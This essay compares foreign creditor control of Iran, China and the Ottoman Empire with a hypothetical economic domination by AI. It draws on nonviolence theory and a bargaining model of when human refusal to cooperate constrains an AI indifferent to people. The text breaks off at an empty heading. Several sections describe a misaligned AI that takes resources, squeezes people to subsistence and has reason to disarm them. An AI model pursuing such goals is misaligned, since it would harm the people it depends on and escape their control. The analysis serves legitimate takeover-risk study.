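# Withholding human cooperation as a lever against economic domination by AI

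## Foreign financial control in Iran, China and Turkey

Withholding means refusing to supply something the other side needs, such as work, purchases, taxes or obedience. Whether it would work against AI systems that had come to control an economy depends on what those systems would still need from people. There is no direct evidence, because AI systems have never been seen in that position, but there is plenty of evidence about an older kind of outside control. In the late nineteenth century, European creditors and companies ran large parts of the public finances of Iran, China and the Ottoman Empire (most of whose core became the Republic of Turkey in 1923) without ruling any of them. Between 1891 and 1943 the three countries ended much of that control through boycotts, strikes, tax refusal, nationalist government and war. Some of these methods worked because the foreigners needed local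 people, while others worked for different reasons.

Economic domination by AI means that AI systems pursuing their own goals hold most productive assets and set the terms for people and governments, without formally ruling. Parliaments and courts could still function, much as the sultan continued to reign in Istanbul while a council of bondholders collected his salt tax. Unlike such AI systems, the bondholders needed people to buy the salt.

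People own and run the AI companies of 2026, so these companies are not a case of economic domination by AI. Evidence about them can show how far AI production still depends on human labor, customers and permission, but not how a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) would behave if it held the assets itself.

### How creditors controlled states they did not rule

Informal financial control is the power of foreign creditors or firms over the revenues, tariffs or monopolies of a formally independent state. In the eastern Mediterranean it usually started with a loan. Governments there borrowed heavily in London and Paris from the 1850s and 1860s, and by 1876 several had stopped paying. According to the economic historian Ali Coşkun Tunçer's chapter in *Sovereign Debt Diplomacies* (Pénet and Flores Zendejas, 2021), a default could lead to armed seizure of assets,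 trade restrictions, a refusal of further credit, or foreign administrators with authority to collect the debtor's revenues. Such administrators first arrived in Tunisia, after it defaulted in 1868. By 1914 they had also worked in Egypt, the Ottoman Empire, Serbia, Bulgaria and Greece.

Foreigners could also gain control through a concession, a contract in which a state grants a private, usually foreign, party the sole right to run a trade, resource or service. Iran and the Ottoman Empire each had a régie, the French name for a company that held a state's tobacco monopoly.

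Foreign control also rested on the capitulations, treaty privileges that exempted foreigners in the Ottoman Empire and Iran from local courts and some taxes, and limited tariffs. In practice the Ottoman government could not raise import duties without the agreement of the European powers. It raised them from 8 to 11 percent in 1907, which increased the receipts of the bondholders' administration. In 1914 it sought to add another four percentage points. France and Russia agreed conditionally, but, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Britain and Germany blocked the increase because they had tied their consent to a dispute over the Baghdad Railway.

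### The Ottoman Public Debt Administration

The Ottoman government defaulted in 1875–76. In 1881 it settled with its creditors in the Decree of Muharrem, which created the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, a bondholders' body that collected assigned Ottoman revenues. Birdal's *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt* (2010) gives the fullest account of how it worked. The government irrevocably handed over the salt and tobacco monopolies, the stamp and spirits taxes, the fish tax, the silk tithe of certain districts and some tributes from former provinces until it had paid off the debt. A council of seven ran the administration, with two members from France, one each from Germany, Austria, Italy and the Ottoman side, and one representing Britain and Holland together. Bondholders, banks and, for Italy, the Rome Chamber of Commerce chose the foreign members. The arrangement was not based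 on an international treaty, and the council was ostensibly private, though its members kept close ties to their governments. The Ottoman government could do little more than send a commissioner to the council's meetings and inspect the books.

Salt was the most valuable of these revenues. A peasant family living far from the salt works usually bought a year's supply at once because deliveries were unreliable. After the railways spread, the family might have bought it at a depot beside a station, where the Administration sold salt at a 25 percent discount. The price included the monopoly's profit, so buying salt was a way of paying tax. The seller was almost certainly an Ottoman subject. The Administration hired him and could dismiss him, but he was legally a functionary of the Ottoman state. His takings went to one of fifteen provincial offices, where local officials did the executive work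 and foreign officials supervised, under orders to report irregularities to the council and otherwise not to interfere. The council in Istanbul then used the money to pay interest to bondholders in places such as Paris, without passing it through the Ottoman finance ministry.

Very few of the people in this chain were foreign. In its first year the Administration employed 5,704 officers, of whom 88 (about 1.5 percent) were foreign nationals. The proportion of Europeans rose later but never exceeded 7 or 8 percent. Ottoman Muslims held roughly 90 percent of the posts, though Europeans and Ottoman Christians held most of the senior ones. By 1912 the Administration had more employees than the Ottoman finance ministry.

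The council probably hired locally in part to save money, but it also had a political reason. Edgar Vincent, who represented the English, Dutch and Belgian bondholders, thought there was "nothing more dangerous to the permanence of a system of collection" than levying heavy taxes through foreigners. He was thinking of Egypt, where he believed foreign tax collection had made a recent rising popular. So the Administration kept the old methods of collection where it could and had local people apply them more punctually. The main exception, Birdal notes, was tobacco, where a new company displaced the existing cigarette makers. Even there, the armed guards who enforced the monopoly were recruited locally.

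Local people had good reason to take the jobs. Ottoman officials were commonly paid little and late, and lived on bribes, while the Administration paid decent salaries on time. In its 1883 report, it estimated that there were about fifty applications for every vacant post in Istanbul. The Administration could not have worked without its thousands of local clerks, but it could have replaced any one of them within days, so a single resignation in protest would not have cost the bondholders anything. The clerks could have stopped the payments by acting together, but they never had a reason to.

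The Administration also needed the Ottoman state, particularly its ships and soldiers. The decree obliged the government to protect the Administration's main offices and local services, but for years officials mostly ignored smugglers who brought Crimean salt across the Black Sea. Then in 1892 cholera broke out in the Russian ports, and the cruisers the government sent to enforce a quarantine also stopped the smugglers. Salt revenue in the region rose by about 50 percent within a year, which is a fair measure of how much government indifference had been costing the bondholders.

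The Administration also spent money on the trades it taxed, because its income grew when the people under it became more productive. After a silkworm disease ruined silk-raising around Bursa, it asked Louis Pasteur for advice, opened a training institute, and required silk-raisers to hold a license. Raw silk output in Bursa more than tripled between the late 1880s and 1914, though booming world demand accounts for some of the increase. Revenue from salt, silk, stamps, spirits and fish together rose by 176 percent in thirty years.

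The share of state income that the Administration controlled depends on which revenues one counts. Receipts from the revenues listed in the decree made up about 13 percent of total state revenue in 1903–4 and 17 percent by 1911. But the government went on borrowing, and new lenders wanted the same security as the old ones, so it placed more and more taxes under the Administration's supervision. By 1898 the revenues from outside the decree already exceeded those from inside it by more than £1 million. 1914-1918-online puts expected state revenue in June 1914 at 28.2 million liras, of which around 14 million, or about half, would go to the Administration.

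Railways account for part of the growth. A foreign company would build a line only if the government guaranteed it a minimum income, usually between 13,000 and 18,000 francs per kilometer a year. Because the company did not trust the guarantee alone, it asked the government to set aside a particular tax, often the tithe from the districts along the track, and to let the Administration supervise it. Several members of the council also sat on the boards of these railway companies, and the Administration generally sided with the companies in disputes with the government.

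### China's customs, salt tax and treaty tariff

Foreign control in China began with the trade treaties it signed after losing the first Opium War (1839–42) to Britain. These opened ports to foreign merchants and limited import duties to roughly 5 percent of a cargo's value. China did not regain the right to set its own tariff until 1928–30.

The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, founded in 1854, assessed the duties. Horowitz's essay on the service describes it as a foreign-led department of the Chinese government. Its formal job was to see that merchants paid the correct duty. Over time it also took on harbors and lighthouses, gave the government technical help and handled the payment of foreign loans. *Britain's Imperial Cornerstone in China*, a history of the service, also lists quarantine, anti-piracy patrols and the post among its duties. Britons dominated the foreign staff, which also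 included Germans, Americans, French and later Japanese. After two decades the service was collecting about a third of the revenue available to the government in Beijing.

Until the revolution of 1911, foreign customs inspectors calculated what merchants owed, and Chinese officials received and kept the money. After the revolution, the foreign inspector-general took custody of it, paid the foreign lenders first, and released the rest to the government in Beijing. The salt tax came under similar control in 1913, when the new republic pledged it as security for a £25 million loan from a group of British, French, German, Russian and Japanese banks. The lenders insisted on a Salt Inspectorate in which foreign officials worked beside Chinese ones. The tax went into foreign banks, and the government could withdraw it only with the signatures of both the Chinese chief inspector and his foreign counterpart.

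Unlike the Ottoman debt administration, the customs service belonged to the Chinese state, so a Chinese government that wanted control of its customs could appoint different people without abolishing the service or buying anyone out. Chinese governments encouraged junior staff to learn the work from their foreign superiors so that they could replace them, and from 1929 Chinese officials began to rise to the senior posts.

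### Iran's concessions, pledged customs and Imperial Bank

Iran had no single institution like these. Foreign control arrived there piecemeal, from two rival directions, Britain and Russia.

In 1872 the shah granted Julius de Reuter, the founder of the news agency, a concession that covered railways, most mines and the customs. He cancelled it the following year. Reuter pressed for compensation and in 1889 received another concession, for the Imperial Bank of Persia, a British bank with the exclusive right to issue Iran's banknotes. The tobacco concession followed in 1890, and a boycott ended it within two years. In 1901 William Knox D'Arcy obtained an oil concession for most of the country outside the north.

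In 1892 the Iranian government borrowed £500,000 through the Imperial Bank and pledged the customs revenue of the Persian Gulf ports as security. In 1900 it borrowed from Russia and pledged the customs revenue of most of the rest of the country. The duties merchants paid on cotton cloth landed at a Gulf port therefore backed a British loan, while those they paid on sugar brought over the northern border backed a Russian one. Belgian officials, whom the government had begun to hire in the late 1890s, ran the customs houses.

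The holders of these grants needed very different things from Iranians. The tobacco company needed Iranian growers to sell to it and Iranian smokers to buy from it. The oil company needed Iranian laborers and some peace around its wells, but its customers were mostly abroad, so it had much less to fear from an Iranian boycott. Its concession, in a revised form, outlasted all the others.

### Why officials and governments cooperated

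Foreign control in all three countries relied on intermediaries, the local rulers, officials, merchants or employees through whom an outside power governs or collects money. The British historian Ronald Robinson built a general theory of this in the 1970s and 1980s. *Cooperation and Empire* (Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues) summarizes his theory as saying that local collaboration helped to create empires, sustain them and eventually dissolve them. Robinson argued that Europeans had never had the numbers to do the work themselves, which explained both how a handful of them could manage whole societies in Africa and Asia and how fairly small nationalist elites later got them to leave.

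Bührer and colleagues accept most of this and even suggest that the thesis may have been a truism. But they argue that Robinson focused too much on elites and divided people too neatly into colonizers and colonized, which leaves out clerks, interpreters, soldiers and guards. They also warn against mistaking cooperation for consent. Force and cooperation were often "two sides of the same coin", and when cooperation failed, a colonial state usually tried to compel it. Most of their cases are formal colonies, but if anything the theory should fit debt administrations better, because a council of bondholders had no army and had to rely on the debtor's police or persuade a European government to send troops.

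The bondholders' most important intermediary was the debtor government itself. Tunçer (2015), in *Resistance vs Cooperation*, compares the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Serbia and Greece. Foreign control restored the credit of all four, but to different degrees, and he tries to explain the differences by their political and fiscal institutions. The Ottoman Empire was the clearest success for the creditors. Its government kept its political sovereignty and chose to work with them (Tunçer, 2015, *Fiscal Control and Political Cooperation*). Tuncer (2020), in the chapter *Leveraging Foreign Control*, attributes the result to a government that was "willing and able to cooperate" and that wanted cheap foreign capital and help in containing powerful men in the provinces in return.

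Foreign direct investment did increase, from an average net inflow of about £548,000 a year in 1859–81 to about £2 million a year in 1882–1913, according to Birdal. By one estimate for the later period, foreign companies brought in £64 million and sent home £54 million in profits. But the government was always short of cash, so the loan it needed that year mattered more to it than the profits that would leave the country over the next thirty years.

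Greece and its creditors both gained less from foreign financial control. According to *Financial Supervision and Political Resistance* (Tunçer, 2015), the foreign commission set up there in 1898 only supervised. It managed its assigned revenues efficiently, but both the government and the bondholders' representatives resented the arrangement, reforms came late or in part, and the country's credit improved relatively little. The contrast supports the view that control worked where the debtor government was willing and able to cooperate. However, the comparison covers four countries, and the Greek commission had weaker powers from the start, so the government's reluctance may not fully explain the poor result.

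Breaking a system of foreign financial control does not necessarily free a country. In Egypt, a foreign army replaced it. Egypt defaulted in 1876, received a foreign financial commission, and was under British occupation by 1882. Tunçer, in his chapter for Pénet and Flores Zendejas, blames the commission's failure to settle the bondholders' conflicting interests. Vincent, who was watching from Istanbul, drew his lesson from the Egyptian rising and the foreigners who had collected the taxes.

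## When refusing to cooperate gives leverage

The idea that people can bring down a stronger power by refusing to serve it is much older than the debt administrations. Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written in France around 1550, argues that real power always lies with the people, who can free themselves from a tyrant without violence by deciding to stop serving him. La Boétie thought people rarely do this because large networks of them have an interest in keeping the tyranny going. The Ottoman clerks who for once received their salaries on time had a mild form of this interest.

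Mohandas Gandhi applied the same idea to foreign rule. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909), his tract on Indian self-government, he argued that Indians had given India to the English by helping the East India Company's officers and buying its goods. Gandhi's most famous campaign, the salt march of 1930, targeted a monopoly much like the Ottoman one. As Martin and Varney (2003) recount in *Nonviolence theory*, the British claimed the sole right to make salt and taxed its sale, so Gandhi walked 24 days to the sea to make his own salt.

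Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the idea into a general theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), which also lists 198 methods of nonviolent action. Martin (1989) summarizes the theory in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*. A ruler's power comes from authority, people to carry out orders, their skills, their habits and beliefs, material resources and the ability to punish. None of these belongs to the ruler personally. To collect a new tax, for example, a ruler needs officials, and soldiers if people won't pay, and both have to obey. If enough people actively refuse, rather than just complain, the ruler's power collapses.

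Sharp called this obedience "consent", meaning that a person could have refused and did not, however severe the consequences of refusing. Consent in this sense does not require approval, and McGuinness (1993) points out in *Gene Sharp's theory of power* that Sharp counted even submission to terror.

Martin thinks the theory works best against an obvious oppressor, such as a dictator, and less well against an economic system. In his example, a factory's employees could in principle walk out and set up production somewhere else, but the police would evict them if the new place belonged to someone else, and the old company could usually replace them with little trouble. So the owner depends on workers in general, and on police who protect property, but hardly on the particular workers who left.

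### When the ruler needs nothing from the people who refuse

A ruler who wants to tax people must keep them alive and working, but one who wants only their land need not. McGuinness reports that Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer made a similar objection to Sharp in 1975. They argued that an invader who wants only territory or resources can drive out or kill the people living there if they are few, and that an occupier of a crowded country may bring enough of his own people to hold it without local help. McGuinness adds that such a ruler still needs the cooperation of his own subjects. The people he has invaded cannot withdraw that cooperation. An AI that could run mines, power stations and factories with robots would not even need human subjects of its own.

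Ralph Summy, a scholar of nonviolence, also raised this problem in an essay on extremely ruthless opponents (Summy, 1994; reprinted in Kumar and Low, 1996). He argued that a ruler can be as ruthless toward people he needs nothing from as toward people he considers subhuman. People the ruler doesn't need have nothing to withhold from him, but they can look for a third party he does depend on and persuade or force that party to act for them.

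Johan Galtung, one of the founders of peace research, proposed a "great chain of nonviolence" in 1989. Martin and Varney explain that he was worried more about social distance than about dependence. If oppressors regard the people they oppress as less than human, their victims' suffering will not move them. But it may move someone socially between the two groups, who can influence the oppressors or knows somebody who can.

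Galtung's version fits the salt march well. Gandhi had hoped that the marchers' willingness to suffer would win over the people hurting them. Martin and Varney cite a study by Thomas Weber, who found that the police did not soften and the beatings got worse. Instead, the American reporter Webb Miller helped the marchers with dispatches that turned opinion abroad against British rule.

The Vietnam War is Summy's clearest case. In his account, the Vietnamese communists had no relationship with the United States to break off, but American leaders depended on voters, an army fit to fight, the loyalty of middle-class young people and some order at home. Opponents of the war, including soldiers and draft resisters, could threaten all of these. The case is less clear-cut than Summy makes it, because the Vietnamese were also fighting. American voters turned against a war that was killing Americans,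 so it is hard to separate the effect of the opponents' refusal to cooperate from the effect of the fighting.

Summy also describes a strike by prisoners in the Soviet labor camps at Vorkuta in 1953. The strikers relied on sympathetic Russian guards, who slipped them supplies and carried leaflets between the camps. The authorities then replaced the guards with soldiers from the Asian republics who did not speak Russian. The strike eventually collapsed, although the prisoners won some of their demands.

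Whether the obstacle is distance or lack of need matters a good deal for AI. A human official may give way because his wife or his priest is horrified, but an AI that gave no weight to human welfare would not, however many sympathetic intermediaries there were. Only Summy's version applies to such an AI, so the chain must include someone who supplies something the AI uses and is prepared to stop.

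In the 1980s the Dutch government commissioned a study of whether strikes, boycotts and other noncooperation could defend the Netherlands against the Soviet Union. Its lead author, Alex Schmid, listed ten conditions for success, including that the attacker depend to some extent on the defenders or one of their allies. He concluded that the Soviet Union was "economically invulnerable" and that only military power could match it. Martin and Varney object that the Soviet Union later collapsed largely without outside pressure. The collapse is good evidence that the Soviet government depended on its own citizens more than Schmid thought, but not that it depended on the Dutch.

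### Mohseni's bargaining model

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a simple model to work out how much an AI must depend on humans for their refusal to cooperate to give them leverage. In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources such as land, energy and materials. The total is set to 1, so humans get a share x and the AI uses the remaining 1 − x to pursue its own goal.

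The AI is fully productive as long as people get enough to keep human labor, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, its productivity falls to a fraction of that level, which Mohseni calls θ (theta), the AI's independence from humans. θ ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it loses nothing when they stop cooperating. The AI's dependence is 1 − θ, the share of output it would lose.

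Each side also has a disagreement point, which is what it would end up with if bargaining failed. For the AI, this is what it could produce alone, minus any damage humans could do to it. Mohseni writes that damage as γ (gamma), a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human cooperation. For humans, it is their standard of living before AI, minus whatever they would lose in the breakdown, perhaps through war or because the AI outbid them for land and energy.

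Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. That can be much worse than the position it held before. When the Ottoman government settled with its creditors in 1881, its alternative was to remain in default, with no new loans and perhaps with foreign warships in its harbors. It could not return to its position before it had borrowed.

The last quantity Mohseni needs is x_h, the share of resources that would leave humans exactly as well off as before AI. He measures human well-being as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share humans hold and s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans hold everything (x = 1) and s is 1, so their well-being is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. After AI raises s, humans are equally well off when sx = 1, so x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need a fifth of them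 to live as well as they did before.

Now suppose that the AI does not care about humans at all. If it cooperates and leaves people a share x that covers their upkeep, it gets 1 − x of its full output. If bargaining fails, it gets θ − γ. It will prefer to cooperate only if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, or in other words if x is less than 1 − θ + γ. Humans are better off than before only if x is greater than x_h. No share can satisfy both sides unless

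x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

If the upkeep level is also below 1 − θ + γ, an acceptable share definitely exists. (Mohseni proves this for cases where γ is no larger than θ, so that humans cannot destroy more than the AI could produce alone.)

The condition does not depend on the AI's capability. An AI that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much with human help and ten times as much without it, so human help accounts for the same fraction of its output as before, and a very powerful AI could still depend heavily on people.

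### A worked example

If s = 5, people need 20 percent of resources to be as well off as before. We assume that their upkeep takes less, say 5 percent, and that the AI could produce 100 units if it had all the resources and full human cooperation.

| Independence (θ) | AI output without people | Share it would leave to people who can only withhold | Damage people must also be able to do (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
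| 0.7 | 70 | up to 30% | none |
| 0.9 | 90 | up to 10% | more than 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | nothing | more than 0.2 |

At θ = 0.7, the AI gets 80 units if it leaves people 20 percent, and 70 if they stop cooperating. Withholding cooperation is therefore enough to make a good agreement possible. The AI would leave people up to 30 percent, and above that it would do better alone.

At θ = 0.9 the AI still gets 80 units if it leaves people 20 percent, but it can now make 90 without them, so it will refuse unless people can also do more than 10 units of damage. If everyone stopped cooperating, the AI would still lose a tenth of its output. Most companies would consider that a disaster, but here the threat of it is not enough to preserve people's old standard of living.

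At θ = 1, the AI loses nothing from a strike or a boycott, so people would have leverage only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output.

These thresholds depend on s. If resources became twenty times as productive in human hands, people would need only 5 percent of them, and withholding cooperation could be enough at θ = 0.9, provided their upkeep took less than 10 percent. Mohseni accepts that growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy people, but only up to a point, since they will always need some land, food and energy. At θ = 1, giving people even a very small share is a pure loss to an AI that does not care about them.

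### Withholding and imposing costs

In the leverage condition, 1 − θ measures what people can achieve by withholding, and γ measures what they can achieve by inflicting harm. A boycott hurts a company because the company depends on its customers' money, whereas a bomb would hurt it even if it had no customers. Sometimes people do both, as when engineers withhold their labor by walking out of a power station and wreck the turbines on the way out.

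Once an AI no longer needs people, their only remaining leverage is the threat of doing damage, and the same damage gives them less leverage as the AI becomes more productive. Mohseni measures the damage, γ, as a fraction of what the AI can produce. If people can destroy 20 units of output, γ is 0.2 against an AI capable of producing 100 units and 0.02 against one capable of producing 1,000, so the same threat matters a tenth as much. To keep their leverage, people would have to become more destructive as fast as the AI became more productive.

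The two kinds of leverage also give the stronger party different incentives toward the weaker one. An AI that needs human engineers has a reason to keep them healthy and at work. But an AI that leaves people alone only because they could blow up its data centers would be better off without them, and it would have a strong reason to try to disarm them.

### Bargaining power

Meeting the leverage condition makes a good agreement possible. The two sides can still settle on a bad one.

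Mohseni represents the AI's bargaining power, which comes from advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position, as a number between 0 and 1. As this number approaches 1, the AI offers people only the minimum that keeps them working or what they would get if bargaining broke down, whichever is more. Both amounts can be well below what people had before AI.

In the worked example with θ = 0.7, the AI would rather leave people as much as 30 percent of resources than do without them. Suppose people would lose half their old standard of living if bargaining failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them just enough to match what they would have without a deal, about 7.6 percent of resources. People would have little reason to refuse, although they would be only half as well off as before AI. The result would be the same at θ = 0, when the AI could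 produce nothing without them.

The outcome depends heavily on how badly people would do on their own. Martin made a related point in discussing Sharp in 1989: a community that can feed and shelter itself with little outside help is in a better position to resist. In Mohseni's terms, such a community has a better disagreement point. People who could still grow food and generate electricity without AI would get a better deal from it, even if they never had to do without it.

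Mohseni also ran the model on 16,384 combinations of values, with γ set at zero. In 62.3 percent of them, the AI depended on people enough for a good agreement to exist. People ended up better off than before AI, without the AI caring about them, in only 36.8 percent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the gap. These figures are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, but they suggest that looking only at how much an AI needs people would be a mistake.

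Mohseni's illustrative path supports the same conclusion. In it, AI becomes steadily more capable and independent, and its bargaining power grows. People need a third of resources to keep their old standard of living, so withholding cooperation could in principle protect them until θ reached about 0.67. But on this path they fall below that standard when θ is only about 0.34, while the AI still depends on them for roughly two-thirds of its output. If events followed a similar path, people could lose most of their leverage while still doing much of the work.

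### Suppliers who can be replaced

So far, people have acted as one party. Suppose instead that several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, and the AI buys from whichever group asks for the least. If a group asks for more than it would get if negotiations broke down (its disagreement payoff), another group can undercut it, so the price falls until every group gets only that payoff. This happens even if the AI depends completely on human labor.

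The Ottoman Public Debt Administration's clerks were in much the same position, though the council chose to pay them well anyway.

People can escape this by forming a coalition, so that the AI has to deal with all of them or none, or by controlling a chokepoint, an input that the AI cannot get from anyone else. Advanced computing is an obvious candidate, and Mohseni applies the result to proposals for governing AI through control of chips and data centers. Such control gives leverage over AI, but only to whoever holds it.

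In one of Mohseni's computed examples, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares about no one, the elite stays better off than before AI until θ reaches about 0.92. At θ = 0.5, everyone else already needs the AI to care about them a good deal to avoid ending up worse off. Much of this difference comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. When he gives them the elite's parameter values, they no longer need the AI's care at θ = 0.5.

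If AI depended on a few thousand chip engineers and power-plant operators, everyone else would have leverage only through their influence over those few thousand, as in Galtung's chain. Galtung also warned that the people in the middle of the chain tend to collect most of the benefits. He thought this had happened in India, where independence did more for the Indian elite than for the poor. Chip engineers might likewise settle for good terms for themselves.

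If several AIs bid against each other for human cooperation, the human share rises, but to no more than 1 − θ. Competition doesn't help people if none of the AIs needs their cooperation, because then none will pay for it.

### What the model assumes

Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that as AI becomes more capable it will become more independent, human threats will matter less to it, its bargaining power will grow, and people will have more to lose from a breakdown. If new tasks for people kept appearing, for example, AI might never stop depending on them, and the leverage condition could still be used to work out the consequences.

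The condition itself does not depend on any particular theory of how the two sides split the gains, but it does assume that they compete for the same resources, that the AI's output rises in proportion to its resources, and that the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Mohseni relaxes the last assumption elsewhere, and also considers AIs that obey laws or have no use for what humans own.

The model's treatment of time is probably its biggest simplification when it is applied to a real boycott or strike, because each agreement has a single, fixed θ. In reality, a party that loses its workers or customers may be helpless for a week, function poorly for six months and have found replacements within two years. Its θ would start low and rise every month, so the people refusing would have to win before it rose too far. An AI that could copy itself and design its own robots might recover much faster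 than any company.

In the basic model, both sides also know how much the AI needs people. In practice, neither may know until somebody refuses, and each has an interest in bluffing. People may overestimate their leverage and start a fight they lose, or underestimate it and never try. Mohseni recommends monitoring both AI's capabilities and how much of what it needs still requires humans, and making AI commit to future terms while people can still stop its development.

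AI systems would also depend on people for more than labor. If they held most productive assets without formally ruling, they would at first need human courts, land registries and police to uphold their ownership of a mine or a power station. Mohseni counts institutions among the things human cooperation sustains. So θ could stay below 1 even if no human did any productive work, until the AI systems could protect their assets without human help.

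### Questions for the historical cases

The same arithmetic applies when the stronger party is not an AI. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it. The stronger party could also be a council of bondholders or a tobacco company, although nobody can calculate an exact θ for either.

For each of the routes that Iran, China and Turkey took, we need to ask what people withheld, who needed it, what substitute the foreign party could find and how soon, and who bore the hardship of refusing. An army does not have to withhold anything, so for war we need to ask instead how much damage the army could do compared with what the foreign power stood to gain by staying.

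The peasants who bought salt from the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, for example, had an advantage over its clerks because its council could not find another population to tax. But a family cannot go without salt for long, so to stop paying the bondholders it needed another source, such as salt smuggled from Crimea.

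## Consumer boycotts

In December 1891 Iranians almost everywhere in the country stopped smoking tobacco, which is easier to give up than a necessity like salt. By early January the shah had cancelled a British company's monopoly on Iranian tobacco. The boycott did more direct damage to foreign economic control than any other in Iran, China or the Ottoman Empire in this period. The cancellation also left Iran with a foreign debt of £500,000.

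### The tobacco monopoly

In March 1890 Naser al-Din Shah granted a British major, G. F. Talbot, control over the production, sale and export of all Iranian tobacco for fifty years. In return the government would receive £15,000 a year and a quarter of the profits left after expenses and a 5 percent dividend to shareholders. E. G. Browne's 1910 history of Iran's revolution gives these terms, which he took from the prospectus the company later sent to investors.

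The price was far below what the company that held the Ottoman tobacco monopoly owed its government, which was £630,000 a year for a shorter term and no control over exports. The prospectus cited this as a reason to buy shares and forecast annual profits of £371,875 on capital of £650,000.

Talbot passed the concession to a syndicate, which sold it in November 1890 to the new Imperial Tobacco Corporation of Persia for £300,000. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, the company paid £83,000 of this in cash and the rest in its own shares.

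The merchants stood to lose most, because the company planned to replace the three or four middlemen who usually handled tobacco between grower and smoker. Antoine Kitabji, who called himself director general of Iran's customs, assured investors that growers would get better prices and smokers would get cheaper, purer tobacco. The Istanbul newspaper *Sabah* disagreed, pointing out that growers would have only one buyer and could no longer seek a better price elsewhere. A Persian newspaper in the same city translated the article. Browne read it on the train to London, where he turned down a job offered by one of the company's promoters.

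### The protests before the boycott

A delegation of merchants petitioned the shah in February 1891 without success. The company's foreign staff began arriving that spring. In May the government expelled a prominent cleric from Shiraz, and several people died in the riots that followed.

The most effective early resistance came from Tabriz, the main city of the northwestern province of Azerbaijan. In late summer protesters there tore down the company's notices and put up revolutionary ones. They telegraphed the shah that they would defend their rights by force. He tried to calm them with the company's offer to employ Iranians instead of foreigners in the province. The Ottoman Public Debt Administration had avoided trouble for years by hiring locals, but in Tabriz the offer came too late. The protesters wanted the monopoly abolished, and around the end of September the company's operations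 in Azerbaijan stopped.

This first retreat came two months before the nationwide boycott. It was won by a threat of violence in a province close to Russia, after the merchants' petition had failed to win it.

Violence did not always work, though. In October the preacher Sayyid Alamgir led several hundred followers in a revolt in the Kalar-Dasht district. The shah sent five hundred horsemen, who killed about two hundred of the rebels and brought their leader to Tehran in handcuffs. The government knew how to deal with a small armed revolt, but it had no similar response when people all over the country stopped smoking.

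### The ruling of December 1891

At the beginning of December a letter reached Tehran in which Mirza Hasan Shirazi, the most senior Shia cleric of the time, told people to give up tobacco completely until the shah withdrew the concession. In a short version of the ruling, using tobacco in any form was "reckoned as war against the Imám of the Age", the hidden religious leader whose return Shia Muslims await. Browne mentions a claim that a cleric in Tehran wrote this text and Shirazi only confirmed it later, but people believed the ruling was Shirazi's and obeyed it.

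Shirazi lived in Samarra, in Ottoman Iraq, so the shah could not arrest or exile him. The government banished the head of the merchants' guild to Qazvin, but this did not reopen the shops.

Dr. Feuvrier, the shah's French physician and the best witness, wrote that the tobacco merchants suddenly closed their shops and that nobody smoked any longer in the city, at court or even in the women's apartments. In a more colorful story, the shah called for his water pipe and learned that his servants had destroyed all the tobacco in the palace. An Egyptian editor published that version years later and from a distance, but Feuvrier's account makes it believable.

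The tobacco boycott was easier to keep up than most for several reasons. Almost every adult smoked, so almost everyone could take part, and giving it up was unpleasant but not dangerous. Smoking was also easy to see. In Qazvin a cleric asked a man to put out his pipe and broke it when he refused. The smoker complained to the governor, who summoned the cleric. A crowd gathered in response and frightened the governor into fleeing to Tehran. Because the company had a monopoly, nobody had to work out which tobacco to avoid.

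The religious ruling also discouraged free riding, which ruins many boycotts. One smoker's purchases made no difference to the company, so each person could have kept smoking and left the sacrifice to others. Because the ruling made smoking a sin, believers had a reason to stop regardless of what others did.

As the bazaars closed in sympathy, the government began discussing compensation with the clergy. On Christmas night somebody put up notices in Tehran threatening to kill foreigners unless the concession ended within 48 hours. On December 28 the shah posted soldiers in the European quarter and announced that he was withdrawing the concession. The unrest continued into January, including a riot in Tehran. Browne dates the final repeal to January 5, 1892. Shirazi's ban ended three weeks later, when a public crier in Tehran announced that people could smoke again.

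### Why the shah gave in

The boycott exploited the company's greatest weakness, its dependence on Iranian smokers. One official estimated that Iranians smoked about 5.4 million kilograms of tobacco a year and exported another 4 million. Iranian smokers therefore made up roughly 57 percent of the company's potential market by weight, and the company could not quickly find other buyers for that tobacco. It might still have exported the rest, but only if growers and merchants kept supplying it.

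But the company had not surrendered when the shah ended the contest by cancelling its contract. It had been in business for less than a year and still had some of its capital, so it could perhaps have waited to see whether smokers would hold out. The shah had little money at stake, since his guaranteed income was only £15,000 a year. But palace servants, shopkeepers and townspeople were taking orders from a cleric in another country, and the boycott had become a test of whether Iranians would obey their own government.

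Jamal al-Din al-Afghani, a preacher whom the shah had expelled from Iran, wrote in 1892 that the shah's advisers wanted European officers in command of the army because Iranian officers would not act against the clergy. Al-Afghani was calling for the shah's overthrow, so he was not a neutral source. If he was right, the advisers had seen that the shah depended on his officers and were looking for replacements.

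Russia and Britain made the shah's position worse. Russia opposed a British monopoly on its southern border, and when the shah asked for its help in restoring order in Tabriz, it only pressed for an end to the concession. Britain was expected to support the company, but Sir Frank Lascelles, the new British minister in Tehran, reportedly concluded in December that the monopoly was no longer worth defending. To keep it, the shah would have had to fight his own subjects with little foreign support.

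It is therefore hard to say how much the boycott achieved by itself. The company was already losing ground before the ruling, and in the final weeks people rioted and made death threats as well as refusing to smoke. Without Russian opposition, the boycott might have taken longer to succeed, or the shah might have found soldiers to break it. But the boycott did spread the protest from a few cities to nearly every household.

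### The price of cancellation

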